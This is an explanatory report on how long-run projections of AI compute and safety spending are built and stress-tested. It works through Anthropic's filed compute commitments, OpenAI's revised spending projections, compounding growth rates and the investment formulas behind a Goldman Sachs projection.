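# Sensitivity reporting for long-run projections of AI compute and safety spending

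## What long-run projections of compute and safety spending are

A long-run projection of AI spending estimates what a company, or the whole industry, will spend over the next ten or twenty years if a stated set of assumptions holds. The assumptions include how fast demand grows, how long a chip stays useful and what a data centre costs to build. Many projections cover compute, the processing power on which AI systems run. Others cover safety, meaning the research, testing and monitoring intended to keep those systems from doing harm. The projections span long periods because companies sign long contracts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has commitments that run to 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Nobody can know today what a chip will cost in that year or how much safety work the models of the time will need.

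### Compute and what companies buy it for

An early analysis, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. OpenAI considered compute "unusually quantifiable" and the other two hard to track, which helps explain why so many projections start from compute.

"Compute" has several meanings. It can mean an amount of calculation. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It can also mean capacity. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI counts the AI chips running in data centres and gives more weight to the more powerful ones. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which on paper performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Finally, compute can mean spending,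 since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had data centres drawing 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the press put its cloud spending for the year at about $16bn.

These quantities grow at different speeds, so forecasters have to name the one they are projecting. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but its computing power roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more work per watt.

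Developers buy compute for training, research and serving customers. Training produces a model, and research covers the experiments used to decide what to train and how. Serving customers, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic's accounts put its compute bill at $8.95bn, of which $2.38bn went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93bn went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, with free public access making up the rest. The serving share was at most 27%, down from as high as 44% a year earlier. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for all workloads, so it can move chips from one purpose to another. A projection of total compute is therefore a weak guide to how much any one purpose will receive.

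### What safety spending buys

Some of the compute in that pool goes to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists the main kinds as alignment (trying to make a system behave as its developers intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). Safety money also pays for defences against misuse. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that rewards outsiders who find ways around its models' safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system the company built to look for the same weaknesses.

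In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work. This is a share of research compute, not total compute. The company counted work that served safety and capabilities equally as capability research, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure also excludes safety researchers' pay. This matters because safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model, as Infobae notes, so a company could do a lot of it and still report a small share.

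Philanthropies also fund safety work. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, for example, support CRUX, a Princeton project that tests AI systems on long, messy tasks. In its first study, an AI agent built a phone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). That sum is tiny compared with a half-year compute bill of $9bn, and a projection of safety spending that counted only developers' compute would miss it.

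### Commitment, plan, projection and forecast

Published figures for future spending look alike on the page, but their authors may be making quite different claims.

A commitment is spending that an organisation has contracted or publicly pledged. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110bn between May 2026 and April 2036, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less. A plan is spending that an organisation intends but can still change. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a plan when he testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025, though contracts may already have fixed part of that spending.

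A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. A forecast adds the claim that those assumptions will probably hold. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute study, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) project about $7.6tn of investment in AI chips, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031, and they state that this is not a forecast. OpenAI's internal expectation that its data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 is a forecast, and it can be checked against the capacity OpenAI has that year.

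A projection is harder to fault than a forecast. Lee and Greenbaum project $7.6tn of AI investment up to 2031. If the total comes to $4tn because one of their assumptions didn't hold, they will not have made a mistake, provided their arithmetic was sound. That protects the author more than the reader, who usually wants to know what will happen. Projections also often contain forecasts, so the two are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future revenue and calculate how many buildings and how much electricity the chips would need. Anyone who relies on the $7.6tn figure is therefore relying on those estimates too.

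### Scenarios and sensitivity analysis

One common way to see how a projection looks under other assumptions is to use a scenario, which is a set of assumptions changed together so that they form one coherent future. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two example disclosures for an AI company. In one, nobody is slowing AI development down, and research into more capable models takes 66% of the company's compute. In the other, the industry has agreed to slow down, and the same research takes 20% while serving customers takes 51%. Changing the research share alone would make little sense, because compute taken from research has to go to other uses.

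Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its assumptions change. In its simplest form, the analyst changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. Epoch AI did this with its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity, which depends on the share of Anthropic's data-centre power that goes to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that raising this share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by 15%, from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 1.11 million. An analyst can stop worrying about an assumption that changes the result so little over such a wide range.

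A driver, by contrast, is an assumption whose plausible range moves the result most. For Lee and Greenbaum, it is the useful life of a chip, which the industry usually puts at four to six years. To keep a data centre running for twelve years, an operator has to buy chips twice if they last six years and three times if they last four, which costs 50% more at constant prices. Lee and Greenbaum find that plausible changes in chip life shift the industry's total investment by hundreds of billions of dollars. The total hardly moved when they made the amount of memory in each chip 25% higher or lower, although memory gets plenty of attention in the press.

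### Why the length of a projection matters

Small differences in assumed growth rates compound into large differences in long-run projections. If a company spends $10bn on compute this year and its spending grows by 10% a year, its annual spending reaches about $67bn after 20 years. At 15% a year, it reaches about $164bn. Five percentage points is a small difference in an industry where spending can triple in a year, but over 20 years it changes the projection by a factor of about 2.4.

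| Years from now | Annual spending at 10% growth | Annual spending at 15% growth | Higher figure divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $16bn | $20bn | 1.2 |
| 10 | $26bn | $40bn | 1.6 |
| 15 | $42bn | $81bn | 1.9 |
| 20 | $67bn | $164bn | 2.4 |

For growth rates *g* and *h*, the ratio between the two projections after *n* years is ((1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*))ⁿ. With rates of 10% and 15%, 1.15 divided by 1.10 is about 1.045, so the ratio grows by about 4.5% every year. The starting amount does not appear in the formula. An analyst who starts 10% too high is still 10% too high in year 20, whereas an error in the growth rate gets worse each year. Totals differ somewhat less than annual figures: the sum for years 1 to 20 is about $630bn at the lower rate and $1,180bn at the higher one, a factor of 1.9. It therefore helps to check whether a headline figure is annual or a total.

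Published estimates of compute growth have differed by much more than five points. In *AI and compute*, OpenAI found that the compute behind the best-known AI results had been growing about tenfold a year, and gave several reasons why the trend could continue. *Training Compute Thresholds*, published some years later, gives a rate of about fourfold a year. Over six years, the first rate multiplies compute by a million and the second by about 4,100. Some of the gap may arise because the two works cover different sets of models, but an investor who had extended the earlier trend would have overestimated compute by a factor in the hundreds.

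Projecting a fixed growth rate far enough leads to impossible results. In what it calls a naïve illustration, Epoch AI supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%, and a year later 112%. These rates can't all hold that long, and Epoch AI expects the two companies to slow down, come to dominate the industry, or both. In a twenty-year projection, the assumption about when growth slows may well matter more than today's growth rate.

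### Who makes these projections, and for what decision

Developers make these projections because they have to order compute long before they need it. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A developer that orders too little must turn customers away or buy short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware. If it orders too much, it may pay for idle chips.

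Investors and banks use projections to decide whether to provide financing and on what terms. In October 2026 a group that included Bank of America, Citi and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* puts the deal at $63bn. The lenders' repayment depends on whether Anthropic can pay rent years from now and, if it can't, on what the used chips are worth by then.

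Energy agencies and grid operators plan for the longest-lived assets. Power infrastructure often lasts 25 years or more, so a grid operator that builds for a new data centre is counting on demand well beyond the life of the centre's first chips. If the demand does not last, someone else has to pay for the lines. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

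Governments need projections of compute when they write rules that apply above a compute threshold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer whose largest model is at a sixteenth of the threshold today will reach it in two years, and the regulator needs staff by then. Safety funders must decide how much to give now and how much to keep for later, when AI systems will be more capable and the useful research may be different. That decision depends partly on how much they expect developers themselves to spend on safety.

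Most of these groups work with incomplete data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training data size and training length for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Independent researchers fill some of the gap with rough estimates. For OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is about 1.75 times the bottom, so a projection's starting point is already as uncertain as a five-point disagreement over growth would make its result after twelve or thirteen years.

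### Two questions for the reader

Anyone who has to act on a projection first needs to know which assumptions decide its conclusion. The conclusion is usually a judgement drawn from the number, such as whether a company can afford its contracts. Suppose the company in the table could pay for at most $200bn of compute in year 20. It could then afford either growth path, so choosing between 10% and 15% growth would not change the conclusion. If it could pay for at most $100bn, that choice would determine whether it could afford its contracts. An assumption with a large effect on the total may therefore not affect the conclusion, and one with a modest effect can be decisive when the company is already close to its limit.

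When to act also depends on what would be lost by waiting. Suppose the company ordered capacity for 10% growth and demand grew at 15%. It would be short by about $4bn a year if it noticed in year 5 and about $14.5bn a year if it noticed in year 10, and new capacity might still take more than a year to arrive. If demand instead grew more slowly than expected, a long contract would oblige the company to keep paying for capacity it didn't need. With safety spending, the loss may be time rather than money, since a developer that finds its safeguards too weak after releasing a model cannot go back and do the research earlier. But waiting also lets the company learn more about the true growth rate and redirect money it has not yet committed.

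## What AI companies have committed to spend on compute

The fullest public account of an AI developer's contracts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the type of document a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It became public on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and again on 10 November. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and Anthropic closed the sale two days later at $83 a share.

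Anthropic reports $900.9bn of purchase commitments and leases in the 10 November amendment, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn. If Anthropic needed less compute than it expects, how much of the $900.9bn it would still have to pay would depend on the terms of each contract, which vary a good deal.

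### What each kind of contract obliges Anthropic to pay

The large cloud contracts are the hardest to get out of. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one party commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it doesn't use, a term known as take-or-pay. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the Amazon agreement is for at least $110bn and the Google agreement, which runs to 2033, is for up to $114.5bn, so the sum of the two figures is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

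Under an equipment lease, Anthropic rents the chips themselves. Its leases for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, last five years, according to Tom's Hardware. The company has also begun to lease chips and data-centre space separately, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Separate leases let Anthropic change its chips without leaving the building. They also create a new financial risk, because Anthropic could end up paying for a building while it waits for chips, or for chips it has nowhere to install.

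Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt in the $63bn arrangement to buy its equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News reports that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the amount the equipment sells for. For example, if $40bn is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15bn, Broadcom pays $14bn to bring the lenders' recovery to $29bn, and the lenders lose the remaining $11bn. Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $43bn. The guarantee doesn't reduce Anthropic's rent.

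Anthropic can postpone that rent by issuing up to $42bn of convertible notes to Broadcom and using them to cover quarterly lease payments. Convertible notes are loans that the holder may exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, which is when it would be most likely to need the notes, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may also convert them at 85% of the market price.

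Other contracts reserve capacity that does not exist yet. The newsletter publisher Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8bn of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that a party has a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to spend $4.3bn of this by the end of September 2027. The other $209.5bn comes later, and some of it may never fall due if the data centres are not built.

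Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are the easiest to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5bn on capacity from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, over terms that extend into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives a rate of about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' written notice, so both contracts could end by the end of June. Seven months at the full rate, from December through June, would cost about $22bn, less than a fifth of the maximum.

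Contracts of this kind also change quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and reports that, in SpaceX's June prospectus, the price was $1.25bn a month and either side could give notice from about August. By October the monthly price had risen about two and a half times, and the earliest date for notice had moved to January. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had requested the short term.

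### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic took a long time to publish a total. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), it left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential filing, in five confidential amendments and in the public version of 26 October. In the meantime, reporters and analysts made their own estimates. Reuters had used an earlier confidential prospectus to put the company's expected spending at $518bn or more over a decade, and MarketWatch counted up to $807bn of potential spending. IBTimes UK cautions that those two figures are not interchangeable. Infobae cites a range of $542bn to $567bn from Fortune. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Tom's Hardware both arrived at roughly $800bn.

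| Total | Published in 2026 by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $320.0bn | Anthropic, 2 November | The filing's table of obligations, of which $313.8bn is purchase commitments |
| At least $518bn | Reuters, September | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| $542bn to $567bn | Fortune | Future compute and infrastructure |
| About $637bn | Kahawatungu | Named contracts with seven suppliers |
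| About $800bn | Tom's Hardware; thezvi | Each author's own reading of the October filing |
| Up to $807bn | MarketWatch, October | Fixed commitments and potential spending together |
| $895.4bn | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, with $69.8bn due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 |
| $900.9bn | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated, with $70.7bn due in those 12 months |

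Some of the gap comes from timing. The maximum for the SpaceX contracts alone rose from $84.5bn to $120.5bn between the confidential prospectus that Reuters saw and the October filing. Some also comes from the period covered, since Reuters' figure stops after a decade and Anthropic's total runs to 2045.

The remaining differences are mostly about what to count. Anthropic's two figures of 2 November, $320.0bn and $895.4bn, came from the same document. The second is much larger partly because it includes leases that have not started yet and contracts signed after the quarter ended. Neither figure includes another $150bn to $175bn that Anthropic expects it may pay under contracts with no fixed dollar amount. Adding those payments to the latest total gives between $1.05tn and $1.08tn. Fortune's range may already include them, since both ranges are exactly $25bn wide, but that could be a coincidence.

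A count of named contracts can also miss some if it relies on one company's filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed during the year. Of 18 relationships, only four appeared by name on both sides. Akamai, which runs a large network of servers, reported that Anthropic had committed about $11.6bn to it, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Someone working from the prospectus alone would have missed that contract, even if Anthropic had included the money in its total.

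The figures range from $320bn to more than $1tn, a factor of over three, and the difference need not involve any arithmetical error. The definition of a commitment is itself an assumption, and for the SpaceX contracts alone it changes the total by almost $100bn. An analyst estimating how much Anthropic might spend would count the full $120.5bn, while one estimating how much it could be forced to spend would count about $22bn.

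Which commitments to count depends on the decision. A lender worried about default needs to know the payments that Anthropic can't avoid. On Reuters' figures, these were about 80% of $518bn, or $414bn, at the time of the confidential prospectus. On the later figures, subtracting the $213.8bn of conditional or terminable commitments from the $900.9bn total would leave roughly $690bn, if the total includes them all. A grid planner would also want to know about the conditional contracts, since they indicate where new data centres may go up.

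### When the money falls due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6bn, about half of the latest total, falls due before 31 December 2030. Anthropic expects to spend substantially all of the remaining amount, roughly $449bn, between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
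| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost Anthropic $5.6bn, or about $22bn at an annual rate. The payments due in the year to September 2027 are about three times that annual rate, and the yearly average then rises by another two-thirds, to $117bn. If payments climb steadily between 2027 and 2030, the bill for 2030 will be well above that average.

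The figure for 2031 to 2045 is low, at $30bn a year, because it covers only contracts already signed, not all the compute spending Anthropic expects in the 2030s. Five-year chip leases signed now will mostly have ended by the early 2030s, the Google contract ends in 2033 and the Amazon contract ends in 2036. Much of what remains after that is probably for data-centre space, which lasts far longer than chips. If the company is still growing, it will sign new contracts to fill those buildings. The signed commitments are therefore a minimum, and even that is uncertain because some contracts are conditional. A projection of total spending has to add the contracts that nobody has signed yet.

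The choice of table also matters here. The table of obligations in the 2 November amendment contains $5.2bn for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2bn for 2027 and $44.4bn for 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If 2027's payments are spread evenly, the total for the year to September 2027 is about $27bn. Anthropic's broader figure for that year was $69.8bn. A cash forecast based on this table would have been more than $40bn too low in the first year.

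### Demand, delivery and the numbers behind the warnings

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while the company remains bound by its commitments to compute suppliers, so a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on its margins. Many customers pay only for what they use, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, and could cut back without closing their accounts.

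Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its compute spending. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and compute spending was a little under four times as high. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $16.96bn, but it is still very fast. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $81bn at the end of October, up $10bn in a month.

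In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0bn, nearly 30% of the quarter's revenue, on the costlier short-term compute that it buys when demand outgrows its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's move from a $974m operating profit to a $567m operating loss to these purchases. Some of the revenue depended on the extra capacity, so adding the $5.0bn back to get a profit of over $4bn would overstate what Anthropic would have made without it.

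It is also uncertain whether the compute will be delivered. Anthropic warns that failing to secure enough compute would pose a significant risk to training and offering its models. Both Anthropic and SpaceX have the right to leave their contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors note that the SpaceX capacity could disappear before its replacement arrives. In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that the contracts would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Neither company has announced a cancellation.

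Some suppliers have to grow enormously before they can deliver. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the largest AI contracts with the suppliers' revenue. The ratio of contract value to annual revenue was 3,133 for Nscale, a data-centre company that supplies Anthropic, and 9.9 for Oracle, an established cloud company. A contract with a company in Nscale's position depends more on its ability to raise money and build than on capacity it already has.

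Anthropic quantifies a few of these uncertainties. It gives the $150bn to $175bn range for contracts without fixed amounts. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That estimate gives a rough idea of how much it could lose by enforcing those terms. The higher interest rate on the Broadcom notes shows the cost of missing a revenue condition.

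Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how its compute is divided among chip types, how many gigawatts it has, or how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Without the first two figures, an outsider can't work out how much capacity Anthropic would lose to a delay at one supplier. Anthropic also warns that margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it. Tom's Hardware reports that warning without estimating the size of the effect, but the published numbers are enough for a rough estimate.

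Anthropic's compute expenses were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Its compute contracts require an average of about $117bn a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $213bn a year, 2.6 times its annualised revenue in October. If revenue only doubled, to $162bn, the contracts would take up 72% of it. If revenue were below $117bn, the contract payments would exceed it. These figures are only a guide, because they treat all the commitments as payable and compare contract payments with accounting expenses, which can fall in different years. They also exclude any compute Anthropic has yet to order. On these figures, the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing for several years, though far more slowly than it grew in 2026.

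If revenue disappoints, Anthropic can draw on its reserves, which stood at $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sale and an accompanying $26bn private placement brought in about $117bn more before fees. Together, those sums would cover roughly two and a half years of the contracted payments if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs. Some of Anthropic's funding comes from its suppliers. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft took part in the private placement, and part of the funding from Google and AMD depends on lease obligations or on their equipment entering service. A fall in demand for AI could therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue and weaken its backers at the same time.

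### OpenAI's contracts and its changing projections

OpenAI has confidentially filed for a share sale but has not published its prospectus, so outsiders have no equivalent schedule of what it owes. They have announcements of individual deals and press reports of the company's internal projections, which are easy to confuse.

The announcements vary in how binding they are. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250bn of its cloud services, and in November OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year contract worth $38bn. The deal OpenAI and Nvidia announced in September 2025 to install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems was only a letter of intent. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4tn over eight years.

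During 2026 the press also reported OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030. The first report put the total at about $600bn, a later one at $750bn and the latest at $856bn, 43% higher than the first. OpenAI can revise these projections without breaking a contract.

Altman's original figure of $1.4tn for OpenAI covers eight years, an average of $175bn a year. If the later projections cover the five years from 2026 to 2030, the revision to $600bn cut the annual average to $120bn. That is a fall of less than a third, although the total fell by more than half. The later revision to $856bn raised the annual average to $171bn, almost as much as in Altman's original figure.

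Another way to read the revisions is to calculate the constant annual growth in spending that each total requires, starting from the $50bn the company plans to spend in 2026.

| Projected total, 2026 to 2030 | Average per year | Annual growth required | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600bn | $120bn | 45% | $221bn |
| $750bn | $150bn | 57% | $304bn |
| $856bn | $171bn | 64% | $366bn |

Revising the total up by 43% implies raising the 2030 spending figure by about 66%, because all three paths start from the same $50bn. OpenAI also has the most freedom to change its plans for the later years, except where it has already signed contracts.

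OpenAI's revenue also depends on the definition used. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50bn, although a figure of about $70bn had circulated a few weeks earlier. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two. The latest projection of $171bn a year is about 3.4 times OpenAI's revenue on its own definition and about 2.4 times the scaled-up figure. Only the lower ratio is suitable for comparison with Anthropic, because Anthropic's $81bn includes partner sales.

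## How a projection of compute spending is built

OpenAI has not published the calculation behind its changing projections of compute spending, so outsiders can't tell whether it now expects more demand, higher prices or easier access to money. When a forecaster publishes the steps of a projection, readers can see which one changed.

### From demand to a yearly bill

The calculation usually starts with demand, which depends on how many tasks people give AI systems and how much computation each task takes. One can rise while the other falls. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But newer uses, such as generating video, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Overall, electricity use by AI-focused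 data centres rose 50% in 2025, although efficiency gains alone would have reduced it steeply.

The next step is to price the computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from an H100 chip in 2023, which cost $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of servers and networking. Leading chips have been getting about 1.4 times faster and slightly more expensive each year, so Epoch AI projects that a dollar will buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, the price of a fixed amount of computation falls by nearly two-thirds in four years.

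Dividing total demand by what one chip can do gives the size of the fleet. A company has to buy enough chips to expand the fleet and to replace those it retires. If every chip lasts *L* years, then purchases in year *t* are:

*N*(*t*) = *K*(*t*) − *K*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − *L*)

Here *K*(*t*) is the number of chips the company needs in year *t*, and *N*(*t* − *L*) is the number it bought *L* years earlier, which retire in year *t*. Once the fleet stops growing and purchases are evenly spread, the company buys *K*/*L* chips a year. A company with a million chips that last five years must buy 200,000 a year to keep its fleet the same size. If the chips last four years, it must buy 250,000.

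Buildings and power equipment last much longer, so replacement chips can often go into existing space. In the simplest version, only growth in the fleet requires new buildings and power, and total investment is:

*I*(*t*) = *p* × *N*(*t*) + (*b* + *e*) × *w* × (*K*(*t*) − *K*(*t* − 1))

The price of a chip with its server is *p*, and its power draw is *w*. Buildings cost *b* per unit of power, and power supply costs *e* per unit. Any of these can change from year to year. The simple version is too optimistic if new chips need more power or cooling than old buildings can provide. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centres designed less than two years ago may already be inadequate for the newest chips.

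Their inputs also make it possible to work out the cost of one chip and everything it needs:

| Item | Cost per chip | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and share of server | $80,500 | 5 years | $16,100 |
| Data-centre space for 3 kW | $45,000 | 20 years | $2,250 |
| Power supply for 3 kW | $7,500 | 25 years | $300 |
| Total | $133,000 | | $18,650 |

The chip accounts for 61% of the upfront cost but 86% of the yearly cost, because it wears out or becomes outdated much sooner than the rest. The yearly total falls to about $16,000 if the chip lasts six years and rises to about $22,700, or 42% more, if it lasts four. These figures leave out interest, electricity and staff. A developer that rents its chips pays for these through the rent, along with the supplier's profit.

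Suppliers may not be able to deliver what the formula requires. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists bottlenecks with lead times measured in years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit. According to the IEA, data-centre investment has also outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so its pace now depends on lenders and shareholders too.

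Spending in any year is the smallest of three amounts: the amount needed to meet demand, the amount suppliers can deliver, and the amount revenue and outside capital can pay for. Published projections tend to model one of these in detail and make simple assumptions about the other two.

### Goldman Sachs: starting from chip sales

Lee and Greenbaum base their $7.6tn projection on Goldman Sachs research analysts' March 2026 estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. To get the industry's total, they assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI compute.

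| Year | Compute ($bn) | Data centres ($bn) | Power ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 494 | 232 | 39 | 765 |
| 2027 | 661 | 300 | 50 | 1,011 |
| 2028 | 808 | 353 | 59 | 1,220 |
| 2029 | 934 | 393 | 65 | 1,392 |
| 2030 | 1,073 | 433 | 72 | 1,579 |
| 2031 | 1,127 | 436 | 73 | 1,636 |
| 2026 to 2031 | 5,098 | 2,147 | 358 | 7,603 |

A reader can roughly reproduce these numbers. In 2026, $494bn buys about 6.1 million chips at $80,500 each. At 3,000 watts per chip, they draw 18.4 gigawatts. Lee and Greenbaum assume that 15% of the space comes from existing buildings, rising to 30% by 2031, so the industry needs about 15.6 gigawatts of new space in 2026. At $15mn per megawatt, that costs $235bn, close to the $232bn in the table. Power at $2,500 per kilowatt costs $39bn, which matches the table. Their inputs also include a 20% allowance for cooling and other overheads. Adding it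 to the 3,000 watts would raise the building cost to about $282bn, so they seem to have counted it some other way.

The projection depends on two important assumptions that are given in a source note. If Nvidia's share of compute spending were 65% instead of 75%, the same Nvidia revenue would imply a total of about $8.8tn. Lee and Greenbaum don't publish a sensitivity test for that share. They also assume that compute spending grows by only 5% in 2031, after growing by 34% in 2027 and 15% in 2030.

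They do examine four other assumptions. Their table for chip life shows depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a chip's price over its useful life. Total depreciation from 2026 to 2031 is $3,989bn if chips last three years and $2,226bn if they last seven. The amount invested in chips is $5,098bn in both cases, so the table shows how chip life affects reported profits but not how it changes the $7.6tn.

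The effect of chip life on projected investment depends on whether the analyst holds capacity or sales fixed. With capacity fixed, a shorter life adds replacement purchases. If operators replaced every chip after four years, they would replace the 2026 purchases in 2030 and the 2027 purchases in 2031, at a cost of $1,155bn if prices stayed the same. With a six-year life, they would not replace any of these chips before 2032. But analysts who estimate Nvidia's sales presumably include replacement orders already. In that case, a shorter chip life would leave the $7.6tn unchanged, and less of the money would go to expanding capacity.

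Each $2mn change in data-centre cost per megawatt moves the six-year spending total by about $286bn. Lee and Greenbaum test costs from $11mn to $19mn per megawatt, which gives totals from $7.03tn to $8.18tn. That cost range looks low, since they also report that new AI data centres increasingly cost $15mn to $20mn per megawatt. At $20mn, the total would be about $716bn above their baseline.

Lee and Greenbaum give no figure for the mix of chips. Nvidia keeps roughly 75% of its data-centre chip revenue after production costs, so its customers have a strong reason to switch to cheaper custom chips. If buyers need a fixed amount of computation, switching lowers their spending. If they use the savings to buy more computation, total spending barely changes. Their baseline is closer to this second case. Suppose a quarter of the compute budget moved to chips that did the same work for 40% less.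 If the amount of computation stayed fixed, the industry would save about $510bn.

They also don't quantify the effect of delays. In their base case, delays postpone construction without reducing how much the industry eventually builds. If a tenth of each year's spending moved into the next year, the six-year total would fall by only $164bn, because only the spending delayed from 2031 would fall outside the period. A greater risk is that enough projects could stall to make investors doubt demand and withdraw. This could reduce the total far more than any change in building costs, but the framework can't show by how much because it doesn't model demand.

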